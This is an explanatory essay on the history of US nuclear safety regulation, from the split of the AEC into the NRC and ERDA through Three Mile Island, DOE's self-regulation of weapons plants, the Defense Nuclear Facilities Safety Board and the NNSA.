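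The two plutonium plants make the best comparison because they handle the same material. At Los Alamos, workers shape plutonium into pits, the cores that start the explosion in a nuclear weapon. At Savannah River, a contractor was going to turn 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and the NRC authorized construction in 2005. DOE canceled the project in 2018, after long delays and large cost increases, and decided to finish the building as a second pit factory. A plant that makes pits does not fit the fifth category, so the building moved from NRC licensing to DOE self-regulation, even though it would still handle plutonium in bulk, now for the weapons program instead of electric utilities.

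### The Hanford tanks in court

The main court decision on section 202 was about the waste tanks. ERDA planned to build 22 new ones at Hanford and Savannah River for high-level waste from making weapons material. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Licensing*, Cotton and Lash (1975) argued on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, that the NRC should license the new tanks. ERDA replied that they were only for short-term storage. In 1977 the NRC agreed with ERDA and concluded that it had no authority over the tanks.

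NRDC asked the courts to consider how long the waste was likely to stay in the tanks, and suggested counting anything over twenty years as long-term. Judge Tamm (1979), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Congress had written "authorized for the express purpose", and neither Congress nor ERDA had authorized the tanks for long-term storage. Tamm reasoned that Congress would have written a very different statute if it had wanted the NRC to judge how a facility would probably be used.

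The decision follows the wording of the Act closely, and Congress had expressly agreed in a conference report that the 1976 tanks did not need a license. But the decision also lets an agency that wants to avoid licensing heavily influence whether a project needs a license by how it describes the project. NRDC did not accuse ERDA of misstating its plans. ERDA expected long-term facilities to be ready 15 to 20 years after it finished the tanks, or around the end of the 1990s. Hanford still stores waste in tanks of that generation. By NRDC's standard they became long-term storage, and the only protection against this was ERDA's statement that it would inform the NRC if its plans changed.

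NRDC did better with a second argument. Tamm found that ERDA had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by failing to consider specific safety features for the tanks, such as thicker and more chemically resistant steel, corrosion protection, and better equipment for removing the waste later. ERDA's own construction contractor had suggested some of these in a study of earlier tanks. The court ordered ERDA to prepare an environmental study of the features, but let construction continue because some of the old tanks were leaking. Under the order, ERDA had to explain its choices in public but did not have to adopt any of the features, though an NRC license might have required them.

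### How the enrichment plants came under the NRC

The list in section 202 leaves out the government's uranium enrichment plants. The AEC had built them for the weapons program, but by the 1970s they also enriched uranium for power companies in the United States and abroad. Contractors ran the plants for the government's account, so section 110a exempted them from licensing. The exemption lasted even as commercial customers came to take most of the output.

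Congress changed this with the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which created the United States Enrichment Corporation, a government-owned company that would lease the plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, and sell their services commercially. The act gave oversight of the leased plants to the NRC, which took over from DOE in March 1997. The government sold the corporation to private investors the following year.

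The NRC set safety and security standards for the two plants and issued certificates of compliance, which it had to renew periodically. It did not license them as it would have licensed new plants, because they were about forty years old and had not been designed to meet its rules. DOE prepared plans for correcting the shortfalls, so the plants could keep running in the meantime. This was a sensible way to bring an old facility under a new regulator, though it meant accepting known defects for a while.

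Congress had already changed the licensing rules for new enrichment plants. According to a footnote in the NRC compilation, a 1990 law removed enrichment equipment from the definition of a "production facility" in the chapter of the Atomic Energy Act that covers reactor licenses, except when a company wants to export the plant. An enrichment company now gets a license under the rules for nuclear materials instead. The 1992 law made a further exception for plants using one kind of laser enrichment, but Congress removed that exception in 1996.

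### Where purpose is clear and where it can change

The line between facilities that need an NRC license and those that don't is easy to apply when a facility has one purpose and one kind of customer. A utility's power reactor needs a license, and a factory that makes plutonium pits for nuclear weapons does not. Even people who dislike the policy would rarely dispute either answer. The line is harder to apply when an agency can choose how to describe a project or who should own it.

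A reactor planned for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska is a recent example. It would supply about 5 megawatts of electricity, plus heat, to a base that now relies on the Alaska grid and about 20 megawatts of diesel generators. The Air Force could probably have acquired such a reactor under section 91 and avoided the NRC. Instead, it asked a private developer to own and run the plant, sell the Air Force power under a long-term contract, and get an NRC license. Ponangi and Haemer (2026), in an analysis for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, could not find a public explanation of why. They suggest the Air Force was following a 2018 law that called for a pilot project with a "licensed" reactor on a military or DOE site.

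Under their reading of the law, the military department decides whether a reactor serves a military purpose, and selling spare electricity to the public grid does not affect the answer. If the department decides that the purpose is not military, the NRC chooses only whether the license is commercial or research. The same reactor could therefore supply the same base under either regulator, depending on the owner and contract, which are chosen by people who work for the customer.

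The word "demonstration" is similarly ambiguous, because a developer can often describe a first reactor either as a test of the technology or as a step toward selling it. This ambiguity is one reason for the current dispute over whether DOE can approve private pilot reactors without the NRC.

The Senate committee knew that its list left out serious hazards. It wrote in its report to Congress that the new regulator would have "no licensing jurisdiction" over ERDA's noncommercial nuclear research and development. It named three areas where ERDA would have to oversee itself: radioactive emissions from test reactors, leaks of high-level waste, and the protection of nuclear material and facilities, including those in the weapons program, from theft and sabotage. It also noted that most of the waste then leaking from the AEC's temporary tanks came from weapons work.

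The committee's answer was an assistant administrator for environment and safety, who would inspect and audit all of ERDA. This official could report problems to the administrator without relying on the people who ran each program. But the assistant administrator worked for the administrator, who also had to deliver ERDA's reactors and weapons, so the AEC's conflict of interest remained at the facilities outside section 202.

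Congress reconsidered the waste sites in November 1978, when it ordered the NRC to study, with DOE's help, whether to extend licensing to other federal waste facilities, both existing and planned. The report was due by March 1, 1979, and had to include a full inventory of federal radioactive waste storage and disposal. The U.S. Code shows only one amendment to section 202 since 1974, which added the mixed-oxide category, so the older waste sites stayed off the section's list of facilities the NRC licenses.

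## How the separated regulator performed

The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished license applications. Existing licenses stayed in force and pending cases continued. Four of the first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

The main change was that regulatory staff at the NRC no longer answered to commissioners who also ran a reactor program, as they had at the AEC. A history published by the NRC argues that this made it harder to override safety decisions for the sake of development. But two serious accidents in the agency's first five years showed that it had inherited much else from the AEC.

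### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cables. The flame started a fire that burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected. Nuclear plants have backup systems that can take over when others fail, but the plant's designers had not planned adequately for a fire that could disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

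The NRC was nine weeks old, so the fire reflects mainly on the AEC, which had licensed the plant. According to an NRC account of the fire, the AEC had no fire protection rule until February 1971.

The NRC's response to the fire is better evidence of how the new agency performed. It issued detailed fire rules in 1980 and an alternative set in 2004. But when the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed plants' records in *Fire When Not Ready*, about a third of the country's operating reactors, including all three at Browns Ferry, still met neither set. The NRC approved Browns Ferry's plan for meeting the 2004 rules in October 2015, forty years after the fire. The group is a longtime critic of the NRC, and plants that fell short often had to take interim precautions, such as fire patrols. Even so, the NRC waited a very long time for plants to comply with its own safety rules.

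### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The control room instruments did not show clearly what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

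The containment building held. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But the NRC handled the emergency badly. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and the news frightened people nearby before the agency realized there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

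The AEC had allowed construction of the plant to begin in 1969, and the NRC had issued the operating license 13 months before the accident.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* gave several examples of warnings that the NRC had received and failed to use:

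- In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also interrupted emergency cooling. An NRC publication listed the incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. An NRC inspector tried for about five months in 1978 to get the agency to look into it, then went directly to two commissioners. They met a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.
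- In 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Unit 2 began commercial operation. The NRC staff called this a "generic" issue, meaning that it applied to many plants, and licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.
- From 1975, the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. It put this off because an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, objected. The control room could not display the full range of core temperatures during the accident, which added to the confusion.

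The NRC had not fully reviewed even the valve that stuck open, because it concentrated on equipment that it classed as "safety-related". It excluded both this relief valve and a second valve that operators could close behind it, because it treated each as a backup for the other.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Kemeny Commission thought the AEC's attitudes had survived the breakup. It quoted a serving NRC commissioner who believed the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It also found that the NRC was so busy licensing plants that it neglected their safety once they were running. Shortly before the accident, for example, the principal inspector for Unit 2 had finished an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

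The delay over instruments is good evidence of deference to industry. But many of the other failures look more like mistaken engineering assumptions. The NRC asked applicants to analyze accidents in which only one component failed, and it paid much more attention to machines than to the people who operated them. Engineers at the AEC and in the industry had worried mainly about large pipe breaks, and a regulator with no interest in promoting nuclear power could easily have made the same mistake.

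Some of the trouble may have come from efforts to make the NRC impartial. Its commissioners followed strict rules against discussing licensing cases with key staff, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that the agency had applied these rules too severely. The commissioners had little contact with much of the work they were supposed to direct, and the major offices rarely shared information with one another. The Senate committee's plan for three equal directors had relied on the commissioners to coordinate them.

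The NRC also hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to run its own inquiry. Rogovin's group reported in January 1980 and was about as harsh. Its report emphasized management and found that the five commissioners could not run an adequate national safety program under the existing arrangements. Both inquiries recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* specified that the administrator should come from outside the NRC and that the president should be able to remove them at any time.

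### The 1980 reorganization

Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had suggested a stronger chairman if the commission survived. According to a summary of its testimony, *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, GAO called the NRC's first five years "complacent" and said that the commissioners had never clearly defined their own role.

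Carter sent the plan to Congress in March 1980 and amended it in May. The final text, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large as *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), made the chairman the NRC's principal executive officer and put the chairman in charge of emergencies, most staff appointments, and preparing the budget and reorganization proposals. The full commission still made policy and rules, decided cases and approved the most senior appointments. In messages reprinted in the U.S. Code, Carter argued that the public could now hold one person accountable for managing the agency, while the commissioners could concentrate on nuclear safety policy.

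This was a compromise between quick decisions and independence. A single administrator whom the president could fire would probably have managed an emergency better, but would also have been easier for the president to push toward faster licensing.

The NRC changed its practices too. It tightened operator training and testing, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, and set up an office to look for patterns in reports from operating reactors. It paused operating licenses until February 1980 and did not allow another new reactor to run at full power until August. Separation had not produced these reforms in the four years before the accident, but it may have made them easier to adopt, because the agency had no reactor program of its own to protect.

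### Did the NRC make reactors slow and costly?

Supporters of nuclear power complain instead that a regulator has a reason to keep adding requirements even when they cost more than they are worth, because it takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues along these lines in *TMI Lessons*. Writing about the Kemeny and Rogovin reports, he objects that reorganizing the NRC did nothing to make it weigh society's need for cheap, low-carbon power.

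The history of reactor orders seems to support this complaint. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and fewer than 30 in 1974, but only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. After that they ordered none for decades. By the end of 2003, American utilities had ordered 259 reactors and canceled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Of the rest, 104 were operable, 28 had shut down and 3 were pending.

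But the decline began before the NRC existed. In the second half of 1974, utilities announced they were deferring about half of all nuclear projects, and they canceled nine reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report from the time that blamed "worsening financial conditions" and lower forecasts of electricity demand. Demand had been doubling about every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the oil crisis. Over the following decade, utilities also canceled dozens of coal plants, which the NRC did not regulate.

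The NRC rarely refused to license a finished plant. It granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Regulation could still have discouraged utilities by making plants more expensive, so the stronger version of the complaint is about cost.

Construction costs did rise enormously. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office published these averages, which are adjusted for inflation and leave out interest on construction loans:

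| Construction began | Average cost per kilowatt of capacity |
|---|---|
| 1966–67 | about $1,300 |
| 1970–71 | about $2,900 |
| 1974–75 | about $4,800 |

Because the figures exclude interest, high interest rates cannot directly explain the increase, though they made each year of delay much more expensive for utilities. The AEC approved construction of the plants in the first two rows, so costs had begun to climb under its permits. But many of the 1970–71 plants were unfinished when the NRC took over, and some were still unfinished at the time of Three Mile Island. Their owners had to meet new requirements partway through construction, which often meant tearing out and redoing finished work. The table therefore cannot separate the AEC's effect on costs from the NRC's.

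Engineers have tried to separate the causes by breaking plant costs into parts. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than to reactor hardware. They also found that safety rules explained only part of a later increase in the cost of containment buildings.

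This points to poor project management as a major cause. Costs also varied widely among utilities building at the same time under the same NRC rules, and some utilities started construction with much of the design unfinished. But regulation also affects soft costs. If a new rule makes a utility redesign its pipe supports, the extra hours that engineers and supervisors spend on them count as soft costs. The study weakens the claim that regulation was the main cause, but it doesn't show that regulation's effect was small.

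Later projects give the complaint less support. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined license, which let a company settle most safety questions before construction instead of waiting for a second license at the end. The NRC has approved eight of 20 applications under the 1989 rules, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Only two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have started operating under those licenses. Companies suspended or ended the other licensed projects because of cost or other factors.

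This evidence suggests that separation did not cause the collapse in orders. Regulation very likely made reactors more expensive, especially after Three Mile Island, but the AEC's critics and the accident would have pushed any regulator toward stricter rules. There is no good estimate of how much cheaper reactors would have been if one agency had kept both jobs.

### The ADVANCE Act

Critics have continued to call the NRC both too strict and too lenient. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its budget, threatened large cuts unless it regulated less heavily. His threat showed that an agency with no duty to promote reactors can still come under pressure from politicians who want more of them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, charged in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the NRC had let significant safety problems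 go unfixed for years to suit the industry.

Congress sided largely with the NRC's pro-nuclear critics in the ADVANCE Act, which became law on July 9, 2024. The Act gave the commission a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC also had to stay consistent with the 1954 and 1974 Acts, including their requirement for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Updating NRC Mission Statement*, 2025).

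The NRC approved new wording for its mission statement in January 2025 (NRC, 2025). Its mission is now to protect the public and advance national security "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology, through efficient and reliable regulation. The older statement described licensing and regulation as ways to protect people and the environment, and did not mention deployment.

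The ADVANCE Act did not recreate the AEC's dual mandate, because the NRC still does not design, fund or own reactors and the legal standard for safety is the same. In an NRC paper on the change, one official compared that standard to the strike zone in baseball, saying that once an application falls inside it, the agency should approve it and ask for "no more and no less". This rule is reasonable when the evidence is clear. But one issue in the Three Mile Island case was whether a reviewer with an unanswered question should hold up a license, and a mission statement about enabling deployment gives staff another reason to let the license proceed.

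It is too early to judge the results. The NRC sent Congress its guidance for staff in November 2025 and has since proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds gains in efficiency so far but warns that further changes could damage the agency's independence and public confidence. President Trump has also taken closer control of the NRC since 2025, which will make the Act's effects hard to isolate.

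### Japan before and after Fukushima

Nobody knows how the AEC would have performed had it not been broken up, so the two arrangements cannot be compared directly. The government reactors that stayed under self-regulation are a poor comparison because most had different designs and purposes from commercial plants. Japan offers a partial comparison because it kept regulation and promotion together for much longer.

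Until 2012, Japan's main reactor regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which called the disaster man-made. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner had both known about the tsunami risk and failed to act, and that the regulator had come to serve the industry's interests.

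Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, which issued much stricter rules the following year. By the end of 2025, utilities had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident. In 2024 the authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because there might be an active fault under it, the first time it had formally rejected a reactor.

The old agency probably would not have made that decision, but separation may not be the only reason. The disaster changed Japanese attitudes at the same time as the government changed the regulator, and courts and local governments also delayed restarts. In the United States, the NRC had been separate for about three years when it missed the warning from Davis-Besse. Separation probably makes it easier for a regulator to refuse a license, but it does not ensure that the regulator will recognize the danger.

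## Nuclear weapons work under ERDA, the Energy Department and the NNSA

ERDA inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories and factories in January 1975 and regulated its own safety there, as DOE did after 1977. Most of these sites fall outside NRC licensing, so they are the best evidence of what happened where Congress left the regulator and the developer together. They can be compared only roughly with commercial plants, because they had older equipment, dirtier processes and far more secrecy.

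### Why the weapons program stayed with ERDA

Nuclear weapons were an odd responsibility for an energy agency. The Senate committee had described ERDA's primary mission as developing the technology for energy self-sufficiency, yet weapons were the largest item in its budget. The obvious alternative was the Defense Department, which would have to use the weapons, but Congress had kept bomb production in civilian hands since 1946. In 1974, Congress put off the decision by directing ERDA's administrator and the secretary of defense, in section 307(b) of the Energy Reorganization Act, to study whether to move the work. *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck 1982) attributes the study requirement to a continuing concern in Congress about civilian control of military atomic energy.

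ERDA published the study, usually called ERDA-97, in January 1976 as *Funding and Management Alternatives for ERDA Military Application and Restricted Data Functions* (ERDA, 1976). ERDA and the Defense Department together compared nine alternatives, which fall into four groups.

| Alternatives | Who would manage the weapons program | Who would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ERDA | ERDA, with clearer reporting of weapons costs under alternative 2 |
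| 3 and 4 | ERDA | ERDA and the Defense Department |
| 5, 6 and 7 | The Defense Department, for some or all of the work | The Defense Department, for the same work |
| 8 and 9 | Another federal agency, or ERDA with that agency's money | Another federal agency, at least in part |

ERDA's main argument against a transfer was that nobody could divide the plants cleanly. In an appendix, its nuclear energy staff wrote that no plant in the nuclear materials complex worked only for the military. The three enrichment plants, which by then served mostly power companies, ran as a single system and had stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, still made highly enriched fuel for the Navy, but this and similar work took less than 5 percent of its effort. The Savannah River reactors worked mainly for the weapons program but also made plutonium-238 for spacecraft and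 heart pacemakers, and californium-252 for cancer research. The staff expected that if the Defense Department took over such sites, the government would eventually have to pay for duplicate buildings and workers.

The staff also gave two arguments for a transfer. The Defense Department could manage all defense work together, and Congress could more easily see what nuclear weapons cost, since the military was ordering warheads that another agency paid for. But the staff thought better accounting would solve much of the cost problem without transferring any plants.

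These were the views of people who stood to lose the plants, but the secretary of defense, whose department would have gained them, also recommended leaving the program where it was. His department would have had to fund the program, which may have made the offer less attractive. Buck reports that ERDA's administrator, Robert Seamans, concluded that splitting management and funding between agencies would harm the weapons program. Seamans also wanted to keep the weapons laboratories because they could do energy research.

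President Ford endorsed this recommendation on May 12 in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Defense-Related Programs* (1976). He agreed that the Defense Department should tell Congress what ERDA spent on each new weapon, and that the government should review the arrangement again after two or three years. By then ERDA no longer existed, and its weapons program had passed to DOE in October 1977 with very little debate.

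### How the department regulates itself

Weapons work was kept in ERDA mostly for reasons of efficiency and budget, which did not settle who should check that the plants were safe. In 1975 ERDA had about 91,000 contractor employees at some 55 plants and laboratories, according to Buck, and a federal field staff of 4,258. With about 21 contractor employees for each federal one, ERDA depended heavily on what the contractors told it.

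DOE still uses this arrangement, with more formal procedures. It issues many of its safety requirements as internal directives, called orders, and writes them into the contract with the company or university that runs a site. Before operating a nuclear facility, the contractor analyzes possible accidents and proposes controls to prevent them or limit the harm. DOE officials review the analysis and can demand changes before they approve it. A federal office at the site then monitors the work, while a headquarters office outside the production programs conducts its own inspections. Since 1988 DOE has also been able to fine some contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules.

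An NRC applicant goes through many of the same steps, but at DOE a safety official can delay production only as long as the secretary of energy supports the delay.

GAO, the congressional auditor, objected to this arrangement early on. Its head, Staats (1977), in *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities Need Better Security*, called the 1974 Act "only partially successful" because it had not given the NRC authority over ERDA's own facilities. He urged Congress to require independent assessments of them, and offered three ways of doing it:

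- The NRC could set the requirements for all of ERDA's nuclear facilities and oversee them, up to the point where ERDA handed a finished weapon to the military.
- ERDA could keep the job, if Congress protected its oversight staff by law from the people developing reactors and weapons. The head of oversight would serve a fixed term.
- The NRC could assess ERDA's facilities periodically and report to Congress each year, without regulating them.

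The NRC did not disagree with taking over, though it warned of complex issues. ERDA saw merit in independent assessment but said that NRC oversight would amount to licensing, duplicate ERDA's own expertise, and burden both agencies for too little benefit. GAO itself raised the problem of secrecy, since more people would learn how the weapons plants worked. It proposed a practical answer, which was to move ERDA's existing inspectors to the NRC and limit access to a small group there. Congress adopted none of the three options.

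GAO compared how the NRC and ERDA protected nuclear material from theft. It found that the NRC had more detailed accounting rules for its licensees but ERDA had stronger physical security, so outside regulation was not better in every respect.

### Rocky Flats, Fernald and Hanford

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which DOE owned and Rockwell International ran, made plutonium pits for nuclear weapons. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to look for evidence of environmental crimes. An internal DOE memo from 1986 had already described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal, so the department's safety staff knew about the problem but had not managed to end it. GAO reported later in 1989 that the performance fees DOE paid Rockwell did not adequately reflect the plant's safety and environmental problems. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty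 to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million, and the plant never resumed making pits.

At Fernald, Ohio, a contractor processed uranium for the production reactors. In 1984 nearby residents learned that the plant had released uranium dust into the air and that uranium had reached some of their wells. They sued the contractor, which argued that it had followed the government's instructions. DOE paid $78 million to settle the case in 1989 because the government had promised to cover the contractor's liabilities. This arrangement was common at weapons plants and gave the companies less reason to be careful.

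Hanford made most of the plutonium for the US arsenal. Its 177 underground tanks held about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste when DOE began planning to treat it. Officials believe about a third of the tanks have leaked. In 1986 DOE released some 19,000 pages of Hanford records, and the public learned from them how much radioactive iodine the site had put into the air in the 1940s and 1950s. One night in 1949, its operators released iodine deliberately for a military experiment.

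Cleaning up after the weapons program will take most of this century. In recent years, DOE has reported a total environmental liability of more than $500 billion in its financial statements. Its 2025 estimate for Hanford alone ranged from about $364 billion to $589 billion, depending mainly on how DOE treats the tank waste.

Self-regulation explains only part of this. Much of the contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when private factories also dumped waste freely and the government was making bombs as fast as it could. A separate regulator created in 1947 might have given way to the pressure to build them quickly. But the violations at Rocky Flats continued into the 1980s, after DOE's own staff had reported them and long after private companies had come under outside environmental regulators.

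Outsiders gained some power over the sites through environmental law. DOE had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the federal hazardous waste law, but in 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled against it in a case over the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. In 1992 Congress let states fine federal agencies for violating that law. State regulators can penalize DOE over chemical waste, including chemicals mixed with radioactive material, but they do not decide whether a plutonium plant is safe to run.

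### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988, the year before the Rocky Flats raid, Congress created a separate body to examine nuclear safety. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) attributes the decision to the Cold War's decline, which made production less urgent, and to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which led lawmakers to doubt that DOE could ensure safety without outside oversight.

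The Board is independent of DOE. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may come from one political party. The Board has about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes. By law, DOE and its contractors must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it needs.

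The Board can investigate a facility, review its design and send the secretary of energy a formal recommendation. It must publish the recommendation for comment, and the secretary must answer in writing. The secretary can reject the recommendation, and the Board cannot impose a fine or close a plant. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it can take the matter to the president, who decides. Congress thus left the final decision to officials who are also responsible for the nuclear arsenal, rather than to a regulator that could have stopped weapons production by closing a pit factory.

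In its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, the Board found that Los Alamos had not analyzed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. The Board has also questioned the design of the new pit factory at Savannah River, in the building that DOE once meant for mixed-oxide fuel. The designers assumed that workers would notice a plutonium spill or fire and leave before they were exposed to any radiation. The Board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a written report and a briefing. If the building had stayed under the NRC, the NRC could have withheld the operating license until it was satisfied.

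In 2018 the National Academy of Public Administration and the NRC's inspector general blamed feuding among the Board's members for poor morale and weaker performance. GAO found that by 2025 the Board had carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management.

### The attempt to bring in the NRC

In 1995 Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary appointed an advisory committee to consider giving outside regulators real authority over DOE. Its chairmen were John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency. *Improving Regulation of Safety at DOE Nuclear Facilities*, the committee's December 1995 report, recommended outside regulation of nearly all of DOE's nuclear safety work. The committee thought few people would trust a department to judge its own plants, and that DOE's many overlapping orders confused the contractors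 who had to follow them. In late 1996 O'Leary announced that DOE would ask Congress to transfer regulation of its nuclear safety to the NRC over about ten years.

Her successor, Federico Peña, and the NRC agreed to test the idea first. They planned six to ten pilot projects but completed only three, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a plant at Oak Ridge that processes radioactive elements for research, and a spent fuel storage pool at Savannah River. NRC staff examined each facility as if it were applying for a license, without taking over its regulation. They concluded that their existing rules could handle most issues, that the facilities would need few physical changes, and that the cost of regulating them would be modest.

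DOE drew the opposite conclusion from the same projects. Its officials gave more weight to the costs of the change, such as rewriting safety documents and contracts to suit a new regulator, and saw little gain in safety. DOE and the NRC had also not settled whether DOE or its contractor should hold the license and therefore answer to the NRC. In 1999 Secretary Bill Richardson decided not to seek outside regulation, and Congress did not impose it.

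The Safety Board had also advised against the change, telling Congress in 1998 that further outside regulation of defense facilities would cost more than it was worth. The Board had an interest in the outcome, because the NRC might have replaced it, but it also knew the weapons plants better than the NRC did.

DOE's objections were stronger for the weapons plants than for the three pilot facilities. A regulator used to power reactors would have had to learn how to judge work with explosives and plutonium, and many of the plants' buildings predated modern safety standards. None of the pilots was at a weapons plant, so they could not show whether the NRC could regulate one. They were a fair test for civilian laboratories and similar facilities. The NRC's findings for those were encouraging, but DOE kept control of them as well as the weapons plants.

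### The creation of the NNSA

While DOE was resisting an outside safety regulator, Congress became alarmed about spying. In early 1999 newspapers reported that China might have stolen the design of the W88, an advanced US warhead, from Los Alamos. In May a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published its finding that China had stolen design information on several American thermonuclear weapons. A panel of presidential advisers under former senator Warren Rudman reported in June that DOE had ignored repeated warnings about security. It called the department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that was "incapable of reforming itself", and recommended a more independent weapons agency, inside or outside DOE.

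Congress chose to keep the nuclear weapons program inside the Energy Department. In October 1999 it created the NNSA, which opened on March 1, 2000. The NNSA runs the weapons laboratories and plants, and now also tests AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Its administrator reports to the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary, but other Energy Department officials cannot give orders to NNSA staff. Congress wanted a shorter chain of command for the weapons program so that it would know whom to blame for a security failure. It did not put the program under an outside regulator, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board kept its advisory role.

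The espionage case that had caused much of the alarm turned out to be weak. The government charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never with espionage. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. The Rudman panel's criticism did not depend on Lee's guilt, because it concerned security failures going back two decades.

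The new agency had serious security failures too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside wall of the building that stores the country's highly enriched uranium. Guards had grown used to false alarms, and some cameras had been broken for months.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the NNSA needed more independence or less. In 2009 a congressional commission led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger (who had also chaired the AEC in the early 1970s) found that the agency had not met its founders' hopes, partly because DOE still imposed excessive rules on it. The commission proposed making the NNSA a separate agency that reported to the president through the secretary of energy. In 2014 another congressional panel, led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies, concluded that the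 experiment with a semi-autonomous agency had failed. It found that DOE and the NNSA had duplicate staffs and unclear lines of authority, and recommended putting the weapons program back under the secretary's direct control.

Both groups identified much the same problem. The secretary remained responsible for nuclear weapons but could not use most of DOE's staff to direct the people who made them, and the NNSA still depended on the department for its budget and many of its rules. Congress has kept the arrangement. A later review by the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration found that relations between the NNSA and its laboratories had improved but that problems remained.

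### The Safety Board since 2025

The Safety Board has lost much of its limited power since 2025. It needs three members for a quorum, and the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that it fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired that January. The acting chairman's term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). A 2019 law bars most members from staying on after their terms expire, so their seats now become vacant immediately. The Board still had one member in August 2026, according to a campaign notice on the website nuclear-news. The notice blamed both Democratic and Republican administrations for leaving seats empty.

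The Board could still make formal recommendations for a year after it lost its quorum, but since January 2026 it has been able to offer only informal advice, as The Spokesman-Review had warned. DOE never had to accept the Board's formal recommendations, but it had to answer them in writing. The staff continue their inspections, and before leaving, the acting chairman gave senior officials the authority to require reports from DOE, according to the Exchange Monitor.

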